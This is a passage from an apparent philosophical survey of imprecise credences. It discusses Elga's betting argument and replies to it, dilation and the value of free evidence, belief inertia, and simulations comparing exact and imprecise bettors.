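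In a 2015 paper, Moss accepts that refusing both of Elga's bets would usually be irrational, but denies that the pattern of gains and losses makes it so. On her view, a person with an imprecise credence has to "identify" with one exact probability in her set whenever she decides. Sally takes both bets if she identifies with 0.45, only Bet A if she identifies with 0.20, and only Bet B if she identifies with 0.70. She would refuse both only if she switched from a probability above 0.60 to one below 0.40 between the two offers, and people can rarely change their minds that quickly.

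Moss thinks people may rationally refuse both bets when they have more time. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz, 2022) quotes her example. Your elderly mother has to move in with you or your sister, who lives in a distant city, and you can't tell where she would be happier. After much agonising, you decide she would be happier with you. A friend then offers you 5,000 frequent flyer miles for five local bus tickets, and you refuse because your mother will need the tickets. The next morning, without any new evidence, you come to think she would be happier with your sister. Another friend offers you six bus tickets for 5,000 miles, and you refuse because you will need the miles to visit her. Making both trades would have left you one bus ticket better off, but it seems harsh to call you irrational for refusing them.

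The example is persuasive, but your opinion changed overnight, whereas Elga stipulates that Sally's does not change. The example therefore shows that a foreseeable loss is not enough to prove irrationality, but not that someone could rationally refuse both bets while her state of mind stayed the same.

Moss says little about what identifying with a probability involves. Lennertz suggests it is a kind of acceptance, which means taking something as given for some purpose without necessarily believing it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence, and a builder may accept that every subcontractor will charge the top of the estimated range. In the same way, Sally could accept that the probability of rain is 0.45 while deciding about the bets, even though her credence still runs from 0.10 to 0.80.

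### A rule that looks only forward

Sud accepts all of Elga's conditions on a rule and argues that a permissive rule can meet them. Three sequences of answers are each best according to some probability in Sally's set: accepting both bets, accepting only Bet A, and accepting only Bet B. If she accepts Bet A now, she will complete one of these sequences whatever she does next. If she refuses Bet A, she may refuse Bet B too, because by then she will consider only Bet B. Sud's rule therefore requires her to accept Bet A and leaves Bet B optional.

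Past choices don't matter under this rule, so after refusing Bet A, Sally has the same obligations as if nobody had offered it. If someone offers her only one bet, and only some of her probabilities make it worth taking, she may accept or refuse. Oddly, the order of the bets matters, because if Bet B came first, she would have to accept that one instead.

Sud also considers a case in which Sally's twin decides about Bet B, but Sally would still receive the winnings or pay the losses. The rule would then leave Bet A optional, even though the same money is at stake. Sud replies that people are responsible for keeping their own choices consistent over time but don't have that responsibility for someone else's choices, and that few would call Sally irrational if she refused Bet A and her twin refused Bet B.

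The rule works for any finite series of choices between two bets on the same claim, provided that the bettor knows what is coming. It fails when there are more options. Sud imagines a game show in which the contestant picks one of Doors 1, 2 and 3 and then one of Doors 4, 5 and 6. The prizes depend on a claim about which he knows nothing, so his credence runs from 0 to 1:

| Door | Prize if the claim is true | Prize if it is false |
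|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | −4 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

When he makes his second choice, each of the last three doors is best by some probability, so he may pick any of them. But whichever door he picks first, one of these choices leaves him worse off than a different plan would have done, whether the claim is true or false:

| Doors he picks | Total if true, if false | Better plan | Total if true, if false |
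|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 5 | 5, 9 | 2, then 6 | 7, 12 |
| 2, then 4 | 9, 6 | 1, then 6 | 11, 7 |
| 3, then 5 | 4, 11 | 2, then 6 | 7, 12 |

No first choice protects him, so looking ahead is not enough. The worst-case rule also works in this game. If he applies it by working backwards, he chooses Door 3 and then Door 6, for a total of at least 9.

A simpler example, which Sud credits to Bradley, uses two tickets that a person can't rank, such as the one on toothpaste and the one on a fair coin. She has to add a cent to the prize on one of them and then choose which ticket to keep. Whichever ticket she improves, she is still permitted to keep the other, so she may end up with a ticket whose prize she could have raised by a cent.

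### Ellsberg's urn, one choice at a time

Bradley summarises a different approach by Susanna Rinard, on which an act is definitely permissible only if it is permissible under every probability in the credal set. Refusing Bet A is permissible under some of Sally's probabilities but not others, so it is indeterminate whether she may refuse it. The same is true of Bet B. But refusing both is impermissible under all of her probabilities, so it is definitely impermissible. This is the result Elga wanted, although Sally gets no definite advice about either bet when she has to answer.

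Bradley argues that Moss, Sud and Rinard all succeed with Elga's bets at the cost of failing with Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow. Suppose a person chooses between a ticket on red and one on blue for a first draw. Immediately afterwards, she chooses between "blue or yellow" and "red or yellow" for a second draw, after somebody has put the first marble back. Each ticket pays 1 if it wins, and b is the probability of blue, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3:

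| First ticket, then second | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Red, then "blue or yellow" | 1 |
| Red, then "red or yellow" | 4/3 − b |
| Blue, then "blue or yellow" | 2/3 + b |
| Blue, then "red or yellow" | 1 |

The top row shows the choices many people make. The second row is better if b is below 1/3, and the third is better if b is above 1/3. If b is exactly 1/3, all four rows tie. Someone who identifies with a single probability, or who has to complete a sequence that is best under some probability, can therefore choose the top row only as one of several equally good options. Bradley adds that a real preference for known probabilities should persist even if the prize for blue were slightly larger, which would break the tie.

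A defender of the three theories could reply, as Bradley suggests, that Elga's two bets depend on the same event while the tickets depend on different draws. Or she could deny that the popular choices are reasonable, though she would then lose one of the main arguments for credal sets.

Bradley thinks that the worst-case rule also passes this test and requires the popular choices. That is true if the person judges each ticket separately. If she adds up her winnings and works backwards, as Sally had to do to accept both of Elga's bets, the rule merely permits them, because the hedge of blue followed by "red or yellow" is also worth exactly 1 by every probability. If the prize for blue rises to 1.10, the hedge is worth 1 + 0.10b, where b is the probability of blue. The rule then requires the hedge as long as she knows that the urn contains at least one blue marble. So working backwards protects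 the rule from Elga's argument but weakens its support for the preference that Ellsberg described.

### Bettors who cannot predict themselves

Sally can work backwards only if she knows what she will do about Bet B. Mahtani (2016) argues in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that people with imprecise credences typically don't know this. If Sally's credence in rain runs from 0.10 to 0.80, she will reliably buy a ticket on rain for 5 cents and reliably refuse one for 90 cents. At 45 cents, whichever way she decides, she might just as easily have decided the other way. For a bet on a fair coin, her choice is unstable only at a price of exactly 50 cents.

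Mahtani compares this with guessing whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets. Someone who has only glanced at the jar will answer if there is a prize, but her answer may depend on a coin toss or a passing mood, so neither she nor an onlooker can predict it. Once Sally has refused Bet A, Bet B is equivalent to buying tickets at 40 cents, well inside her range, so she can't tell in advance whether she will accept it.

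This strengthens Elga's challenge. A theory of imprecise credences has to accommodate the unstable betting of people who have them, and also explain why refusing both bets is irrational. Mahtani argues that the worst-case rule doesn't fit the instability and that permissive rules don't explain the irrationality. The best remaining candidates are the rules about plans and sequences, if their defenders can answer Elga's objection about Sally's two situations.

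Unpredictability is less of a problem for the worst-case rule than this suggests. Suppose Sally expects to decide about Bet B by tossing a coin, whatever she does about Bet A. If she accepts Bet A, her expected gain is at worst 0, the average of 5 if she also accepts Bet B and −5 if she doesn't. If she refuses Bet A, her expected gain is at worst −3.75. She should still accept Bet A, as she should whenever she expects to accept Bet B more than about 29% of the time. Sud's rule does not require her to predict her second choice. Mahtani could reply that Sally's answer to Bet A is equally unpredictable, but then no rule describes what Sally does, and the only question is what she ought to do.

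Noise can produce the same instability, as it can with repeated forecasts. Suppose someone judges the chance of rain afresh for each bet, and her credence is exact but noisy, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. She will refuse Bet A whenever her credence is above 0.60 and Bet B whenever it is below 0.40, so she will refuse both about 9% of the time. Elga's argument does not count against her, because it assumes that Sally's opinion stays the same.

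Mahtani allows that someone with exact credences might still bet unstably, which raises a problem for Elga. If exact credences don't guarantee stable betting, then having them doesn't explain why nobody sensible would refuse both bets. If they do guarantee it, then practically everyone is irrational, because practically everyone bets unstably. Elga could reply that these people only fall short of perfect rationality. But refusing both bets looks foolish in the ordinary sense, and a standard that nobody meets doesn't explain why ordinary people would avoid doing so.

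### The premise in dispute

In a July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo linked to Elga's paper. Grilo agrees with Elga, and so is not troubled by an argument that imprecise credences leave impartial altruists with no justification for preferring any action over another.

A commenter named Michael replied that Sally should accept Bet A because this ensures that she won't refuse both bets, which is close to Sud's reasoning. Grilo objected that imprecise credences were supposed to make Bet A optional. Michael answered that Bet A would be optional on its own, but not when Bet B is about to follow. This seems right, and defenders of imprecise credences can accept it, since knowing about Bet B changes what Sally can achieve by accepting Bet A.

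Another commenter, Evan, proposed treating the offers as a single choice among four options and ruling out the option of refusing both bets. Evan admitted that this comes close to the rule about sequences. The proposal also relies on Sally not changing her mind if she refuses Bet A intending to accept Bet B. Michael asked why she couldn't simply care about avoiding a worse result than she could have had. Grilo found it very counterintuitive that this should matter to someone who cares only about money.

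Everyone in that exchange assumed that refusing both bets is irrational. Elga needs this premise together with the claim that Sally's decision about Bet B can't depend on what she did about Bet A, and the two are hard to combine. If her second answer should depend only on its own consequences, her earlier refusal of Bet A no longer matters, but calling two refusals irrational means judging her answers together. A person with an exact credence meets both demands automatically, because if she refuses Bet A, she thinks rain is at least 60% likely and so wants Bet B anyway. The game with six doors shows that the demands sometimes conflict for someone who treats bets inside her range as optional.

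The disagreement is therefore about whether rationality always forbids a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse than another series, even if each choice is permissible when she makes it. Elga relies on the intuition that it does. Levi, Moss, and Bradley and Steele deny it. The intuition is much stronger for two bets a moment apart than for bus tickets and air miles a day apart.

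## Can new evidence make an imprecise bettor worse off?

In Elga's argument, Sally learns nothing between the two bets. When someone with an imprecise credence does learn something, her range of probabilities usually narrows. Sometimes, though, it widens no matter what she learns, an effect philosophers call dilation. She may then have a reason to avoid free evidence.

### A claim on each side of a coin

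Roger White gave the best-known example in 2010, and Topey retells it in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. Jack has a coin that Mark knows is fair. Jack knows whether some claim X is true, but Mark has no idea. Jack paints the coin so that Mark can't tell heads from tails, then writes X on one side and not-X on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with X showing.

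Suppose Mark's probability for X was x. The toss doesn't depend on whether X is true, so there are four cases:

| Case | Probability before the toss | Side that shows |
|---|---|---|
| X is true, heads | x/2 | X |
| X is true, tails | x/2 | not-X |
| X is false, heads | (1 − x)/2 | not-X |
| X is false, tails | (1 − x)/2 | X |

X shows in the top and bottom rows, which have a total probability of 1/2. Of these, only the top row has the coin landing heads, so the probability of heads is now x/2 divided by 1/2, or x. If not-X had shown, the probability of heads would have been 1 − x.

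Now suppose Mark's credence in X runs from 0.10 to 0.90. Before the toss, every probability function in his credal set gives heads a probability of 0.50. Afterwards, they give heads probabilities ranging from 0.10 to 0.90, whichever side shows.

Before the toss, Mark would buy a ticket on heads at any price below 0.50 and sell one at any price above it. Now he is sure to buy only below 0.10 and sure to sell only above 0.90. If someone offers him a ticket on heads for 0.40, he expects to gain 10 cents before he looks at the coin. After he looks, his expected gain ranges from −30 to 50 cents, so he declines under both the worst-case rule and Bewley's inertia.

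### The reflection objection

White's main objection uses Reflection, the principle that a person's credence now should match the credence she expects to have later. Before the toss, Mark knows that his credence in heads will soon run from 0.10 to 0.90. Reflection implies that it should already have that range. That would be absurd, because he knows that the coin is fair. The usual exceptions to Reflection don't apply, because Mark isn't going to forget anything or take a drug.

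If Mark kept his credence in heads at 0.50 after X showed, he would have to narrow his credence in X to 0.50 as well, because heads and X would then be either both true or both false. He would have to do the same if not-X showed. Reflection would then require him to start with a credence of 0.50 in X, and White concludes that Mark's credence should have been exact all along.

James Joyce replied that Mark's state depends on which side shows. A function that gave X a probability of 0.90 gives heads 0.90 if X shows and 0.10 if not-X shows. A function that gave X 0.10 does the reverse. The two possible states are mirror images with the same range.

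If X shows, a ticket on heads and a ticket on not-X together pay exactly 1 dollar, so Mark will pay up to 1 dollar for the pair. If not-X shows, the same pair pays either 2 dollars or nothing, and Mark, if he is cautious, will pay only 20 cents for it.

Topey doesn't think this difference matters, because similar differences don't block Reflection when credences are exact. Suppose Mark can't remember who was at his party. His credence is 0.30 for Amanda and 0.70 each for Becky and Carl. A friend promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were both there or both absent, or the same about Amanda and Carl. In Topey's version, Mark will put Amanda's presence at 0.50 either way, so he should put it at 0.50 now, even though he doesn't know which he will hear.

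Topey also draws an awkward consequence from Joyce's reply. When Mark looks at the coin, his credence in heads equals his credence in whichever of X and not-X shows. If his credence in heads would differ between the two cases, and looking at the coin doesn't change his opinion of X, then his credences in X and not-X must have differed from the start, although he had no evidence either way.

Joyce's argument is the stronger one. In the party example, Mark's number for Amanda is the same whatever he hears, but in the coin example, every function except the one at 0.50 gives heads a different number depending on which side shows. Each function also satisfies Reflection, because x and 1 − x are equally likely and average 0.50. The consequence for X and not-X is no stranger than Ellsberg's urn, where blue and yellow have the same range but any function that raises one lowers the other.

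### Whether the visible side is evidence

Dilation is less odd than it seems, because the painted side Mark sees can be evidence about how the fair coin landed. It is irrelevant only if his probability for X is exactly 0.50. Someone 90% sure of X would take a visible X as strong evidence of heads, and someone 90% sure that X is false would take it as strong evidence of tails. Mark's credal set contains both opinions, so he can't dismiss the visible side as irrelevant.

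Arthur Paul Pedersen and Gregory Wheeler point out in *Demystifying Dilation* (2014) that dilation can't happen if a person knows that the claim is statistically independent of what she is about to learn, because no function in her set would then change the probability it gives the claim. They add that statistical independence is only one of several notions of independence for imprecise probabilities. Nielsen and Stewart show in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation* that some of Pedersen and Wheeler's more general results about when dilation occurs are false, but known statistical independence still rules it out.

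Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum argued in 2015 that White's story was bound to produce a surprising result, because Mark learns that two claims are either both true or both false. Learning this has surprising effects on exact credences too. For example, if two independent claims have probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80, learning that they have the same truth value moves both to 0.50.

Dilation also occurs in the old puzzle of the three prisoners, which *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) discusses. One prisoner will be paroled and the other two executed. Prisoner A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the guard truthfully names B. If A is the one to be paroled, the guard could have named either B or C. Let g be the probability that he would name B in that case. A's chance of living is now g/(1 + g), which is 1/3 if the guard chooses by tossing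 a coin. But if A knows nothing about how the guard chooses, g could be anything from 0 to 1, and A's chance goes from exactly 1/3 to a range from 0 to 1/2. The same happens if the guard names C.

One could avoid dilation by changing the updating rule or by allowing only credal sets that never dilate. Bradley and Steele examine both options in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*. In a separate paper on free evidence, they conclude that dilation is not a good reason to stop updating each function by conditionalization. That seems right about belief, but the harm from dilation is easier to see in Mark's choices.

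### Paying not to know

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an exact bettor who conditionalizes and maximizes her expected gain never has a reason to avoid free evidence. Looking at it before she chooses never lowers her expected gain, and raises it if the evidence might change her choice. Evidence is free if looking at it costs nothing and leaves the outcomes unchanged. Telling someone who the murderer is before she reads *Murder on the Orient Express* isn't free in this sense, because it makes the book less enjoyable.

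Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, explain the theorem with two urns. Urn 1 contains 8 black marbles and 2 white ones, and Urn 2 contains 2 black and 8 white. Someone flips a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. A bettor can take a bet that wins 3 dollars if the marble is black and loses 1 dollar if it is white, which is the same as buying four tickets on black at 25 cents each.

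| Expected gain in dollars | Urn 1 | Urn 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 2.20 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best choice for each urn | 2.20 | 0 | 1.10 |

If she doesn't know which urn it is, she bets and expects 1 dollar. If she finds out first, she bets only when it is Urn 1 and expects 1.10 dollars. The proof works for any number of options and any evidence. She can always choose the same option in every column, so the average of the best values in each column can't be lower than the best average for a single option.

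Now suppose she knows only that each urn holds ten marbles and that, across both urns, ten are black and ten are white. The probability of black is still exactly 0.50, and the bet is still worth 1 dollar. But once she learns which urn it is, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, so her expected gain could be anything from −1 to 3 dollars. Under the worst-case rule, she will refuse the bet whichever urn it is. Because she can foresee this, she will pay up to 1 dollar to avoid learning which urn it is.

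Bradley and Steele imagine her credal set as a committee. Mrs Black is sure all the black marbles are in Urn 1, and Mr White is sure they are all in Urn 2. If either could decide alone, looking would be worth 1.50 dollars, as Good's theorem implies. But each knows that the committee will refuse the bet after looking, so both vote not to look.

The worst-case rule shares this problem with any rule that ranks all options but allows the following pattern. Suppose a person prefers A to B, but prefers the package "B if Z is true, otherwise C" to the package "A if Z is true, otherwise C". If she learns whether Z is true before choosing, she will take A when it is, and so end up with the package she likes less. She will therefore pay not to find out whether Z is true.

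Maximality, which doesn't rank all options, does better. Mrs Black values looking at 1.50 dollars if the later choices suit her and at −0.50 if they all go against her. She values not looking at 1 dollar, which lies in between, so maximality permits either. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule always permits looking at free evidence. Each function in the set recommends a possible series of later choices, and Good's theorem guarantees that, according to that function, looking and then making those choices is at least as good as not looking.

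However, maximality also permits her to pay not to learn free evidence. Bradley and Steele accept this and argue that no plausible rule for imprecise credences avoids it. They instead require only that a rule never oblige a person to avoid free evidence. They applied the same low standard to Elga's two bets, and it is open to the same complaint here. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) proves that imprecise bettors value evidence in another way, by deferring, in a certain sense, to the opinions they would have after learning it.

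In these examples, the bettor loses because she chooses again after the evidence has widened her range, not because of the evidence itself. A plan to bet regardless of which urn it is has an expected gain of exactly 1 dollar under every function. If she could place the bet before looking, or trust herself to keep to the plan, she would have no reason to pay. This is another case of the dispute over whether a rational person should stick to her plans.

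### Beliefs that evidence cannot move

With some credal sets, evidence has no effect at all. Suppose a person knows nothing about a coin's bias. Statisticians often use a probability function that works as if she had already seen a heads and b tails. After h heads in n real tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

Laplace's rule of succession is the case where a and b are both 1. To represent complete ignorance, one might include every function of this kind in the credal set, so that the probability of heads ranges from 0 to 1.

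Then, even after 100 heads in a row, the person is still unwilling to pay anything for a ticket on heads. A function that started with 1 head and 999,999 tails still gives heads a probability of only about 0.0001, and other functions give it even less. Philosophers call this belief inertia. (Bewley's inertia is about choices.) A narrower range can also stay the same if the functions at its ends don't respond to evidence.

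One remedy is to leave out the probability functions that change least with new evidence. In *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025) test a set in which each function starts from 100 imaginary tosses, with the number of heads varying from 1 to 99 across the set. The set's range of probabilities for heads is 0.98 wide at first, 0.49 after 100 real tosses and 0.09 after 1,000. But a set like this no longer represents complete ignorance. For example, all its functions give probability 1 to getting at least one head in an endless series of tosses.

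In 2022, Seamus Bradley defended a more drastic remedy called Alpha Cut. After each piece of evidence, a person discards any probability function that gave the evidence less than α times the highest probability any of her functions gave it. Suppose α is 0.75 and she starts with a function for each of a coin's possible fixed biases. If the first toss lands heads, the highest probability any function gave that result is 1, so she keeps only the functions that gave it at least 0.75. Her range for heads shrinks from 0 to 1 down to 0.75 to 1.

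She has now ruled out a fair coin after a single toss, which Peden and colleagues rightly find excessive. A lower α would prevent this for a coin, but not in every case. With α at 0.5, one roll of a die would rule out a fair die.

Peden and colleagues also object that the range stays at 0.75 to 1 even after 200 heads in a row. They further object that after three heads and a tail, their Alpha Cut player has a range of about 0.74 to 0.98 for heads and 0.72 to 0.96 for tails. The player will therefore buy a ticket on each for 0.60, paying 1.20 for two tickets that together return exactly one dollar.

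Both complaints depend on how they apply the rule. They set the lower probability of the next toss at 0.75 times the upper one, separately for heads and tails. Their own definition instead compares probability functions by the probability each gave to the evidence. Under that definition, only chances of heads above about 0.9986 would be kept after 200 heads in a row, since a coin with a 0.75 chance of heads would produce that run only about 1 time in 10²⁵. After three heads and a tail, also under that definition, the range would be about 0.57 to 0.89 for heads and 0.11 to 0.43 for tails, so nobody would pay 0.60 for a ticket on tails.

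Peden and colleagues prefer a method they call Calibration, which is based on work by Henry Kyburg and Jon Williamson and sets the range using a statistical confidence interval. A bettor who uses it can start with a range of 0 to 1 and still learn from evidence. After one head, the range is 0.25 to 1, and after 292 heads in a row it is about 0.995 to 1. These figures require a significance level of 0.5, far higher than scientists would use. Calibration also departs from conditionalization, so the bettor can end up accepting bets at different times that together guarantee a loss (a diachronic Dutch book).

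### Exact and imprecise players in the same game

*The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2024) uses computer simulations to compare how well exact and imprecise players bet. In each game, a player sees four tosses of a coin of unknown bias. The computer then draws a price at random between 0 and 1, and the player may buy or sell a ticket on the next toss landing heads at that price, or decline. Each test has 1,000 games with the same coin, and the player remembers all earlier tosses. The coin's chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the test.

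The exact player used Laplace's rule and maximised expected gain. The imprecise players started with a set of functions ranging from biased towards tails to biased towards heads, and used nine decision rules. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, a summary of the research, reports that the exact player earned significantly more on average. It consistently won with strongly biased coins, and no imprecise player beat it with any coin, though some matched it.

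The imprecise players' caution didn't even protect them from net losses. Those that often declined bets also missed early winnings that could have made up for later losses. Radzvilas and colleagues call this the ambiguity dilemma, in which a credal set that represents ignorance more faithfully leads to worse bets. In *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, they and Tortoli found the same problem in Dempster–Shafer theory, a rival theory of uncertain evidence.

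In the later paper, Peden and colleagues used the same game and the most successful imprecise rule, which they call Optimist. It gives a weight of 3/4 to a bet's highest expected gain and 1/4 to its lowest. Suppose 8 of the first 9 tosses land heads and the price is 0.70. The exact player puts the probability of heads at 9/11, or 0.82, and buys. The Optimist player's range is 0.08 to 0.98, which gives buying a score of 0.06 and selling a score of 0.39, so this player sells. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.9, the Optimist player loses 20 cents on average.

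This player makes the same choices as an exact player whose probability is the midpoint of its range. If L and U are the ends of the range, the score for buying exceeds the score for selling by L + U − 2 × price, so the player always buys below the midpoint and sells above it. With the set that Peden and colleagues chose, the midpoint is (50 + h)/(100 + n), which is the probability of someone who has already seen 50 heads and 50 tails. The simulation therefore in effect compares two exact players, one who starts with an open mind and one who starts fairly confident that the coin is fair.

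The random prices also make the game a squared-error score. A player who acts on probability m when the true chance is T earns, on average, (m − T)² less than one who knows T. This gives the following average gains per game:

| Game | Tosses seen | Exact player, chance of 0.9 | Optimist, chance of 0.9 | Exact player, chance of 0.5 | Optimist, chance of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 38.2 cents | 26.2 cents | 22.2 cents | 25.0 cents |
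| 10 | 49 | 40.8 cents | 33.8 cents | 24.5 cents | 24.9 cents |
| 100 | 499 | 41.0 cents | 40.5 cents | 25.0 cents | 25.0 cents |

The Optimist loses most in the first few dozen games with a strongly biased coin. With a fair coin, it starts slightly ahead because its midpoint is already correct, but this advantage soon disappears.

Switching to Alpha Cut made no significant difference to the results, which surprised Peden and colleagues because they expected faster learning to help. But raising the lower probabilities of both heads and tails barely changes which side the player chooses, and even moves the player's effective probability slightly closer to 0.50. Testing Alpha Cut as they define it might give a different result. A variant that used only the range for whichever side had come up more often matched the exact player at 0.1 and 0.9 but did worse in between. Calibration with the Optimist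 rule matched the exact player with every coin, even though it started with a range of 0 to 1.

The dilemma is real for the sets the researchers tested, but it arises because those sets respond slowly to evidence, not because they start wide. Suppose the set still gives heads a starting range of 0.01 to 0.99 but carries the weight of only 2 imaginary tosses instead of 100. After h heads in n tosses, the midpoint is (1 + h)/(2 + n), which is Laplace's rule, so the Optimist would make the same bets as the exact player. A cautious player with this set would also miss little, since after 49 tosses its range is only about 0.04 wide. Defenders of imprecise credences may find that too narrow, because the share of heads in 49 tosses of a fair coin typically differs from the true chance by about 0.07.

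These players also bet against random prices, so nobody could exploit them or respond to what they did. *The Evolution of Ambiguous Beliefs* reports evolutionary simulations in which sensitivity to unknown probabilities can be an advantage when the outcome depends on other people's choices, especially when people need to coordinate.
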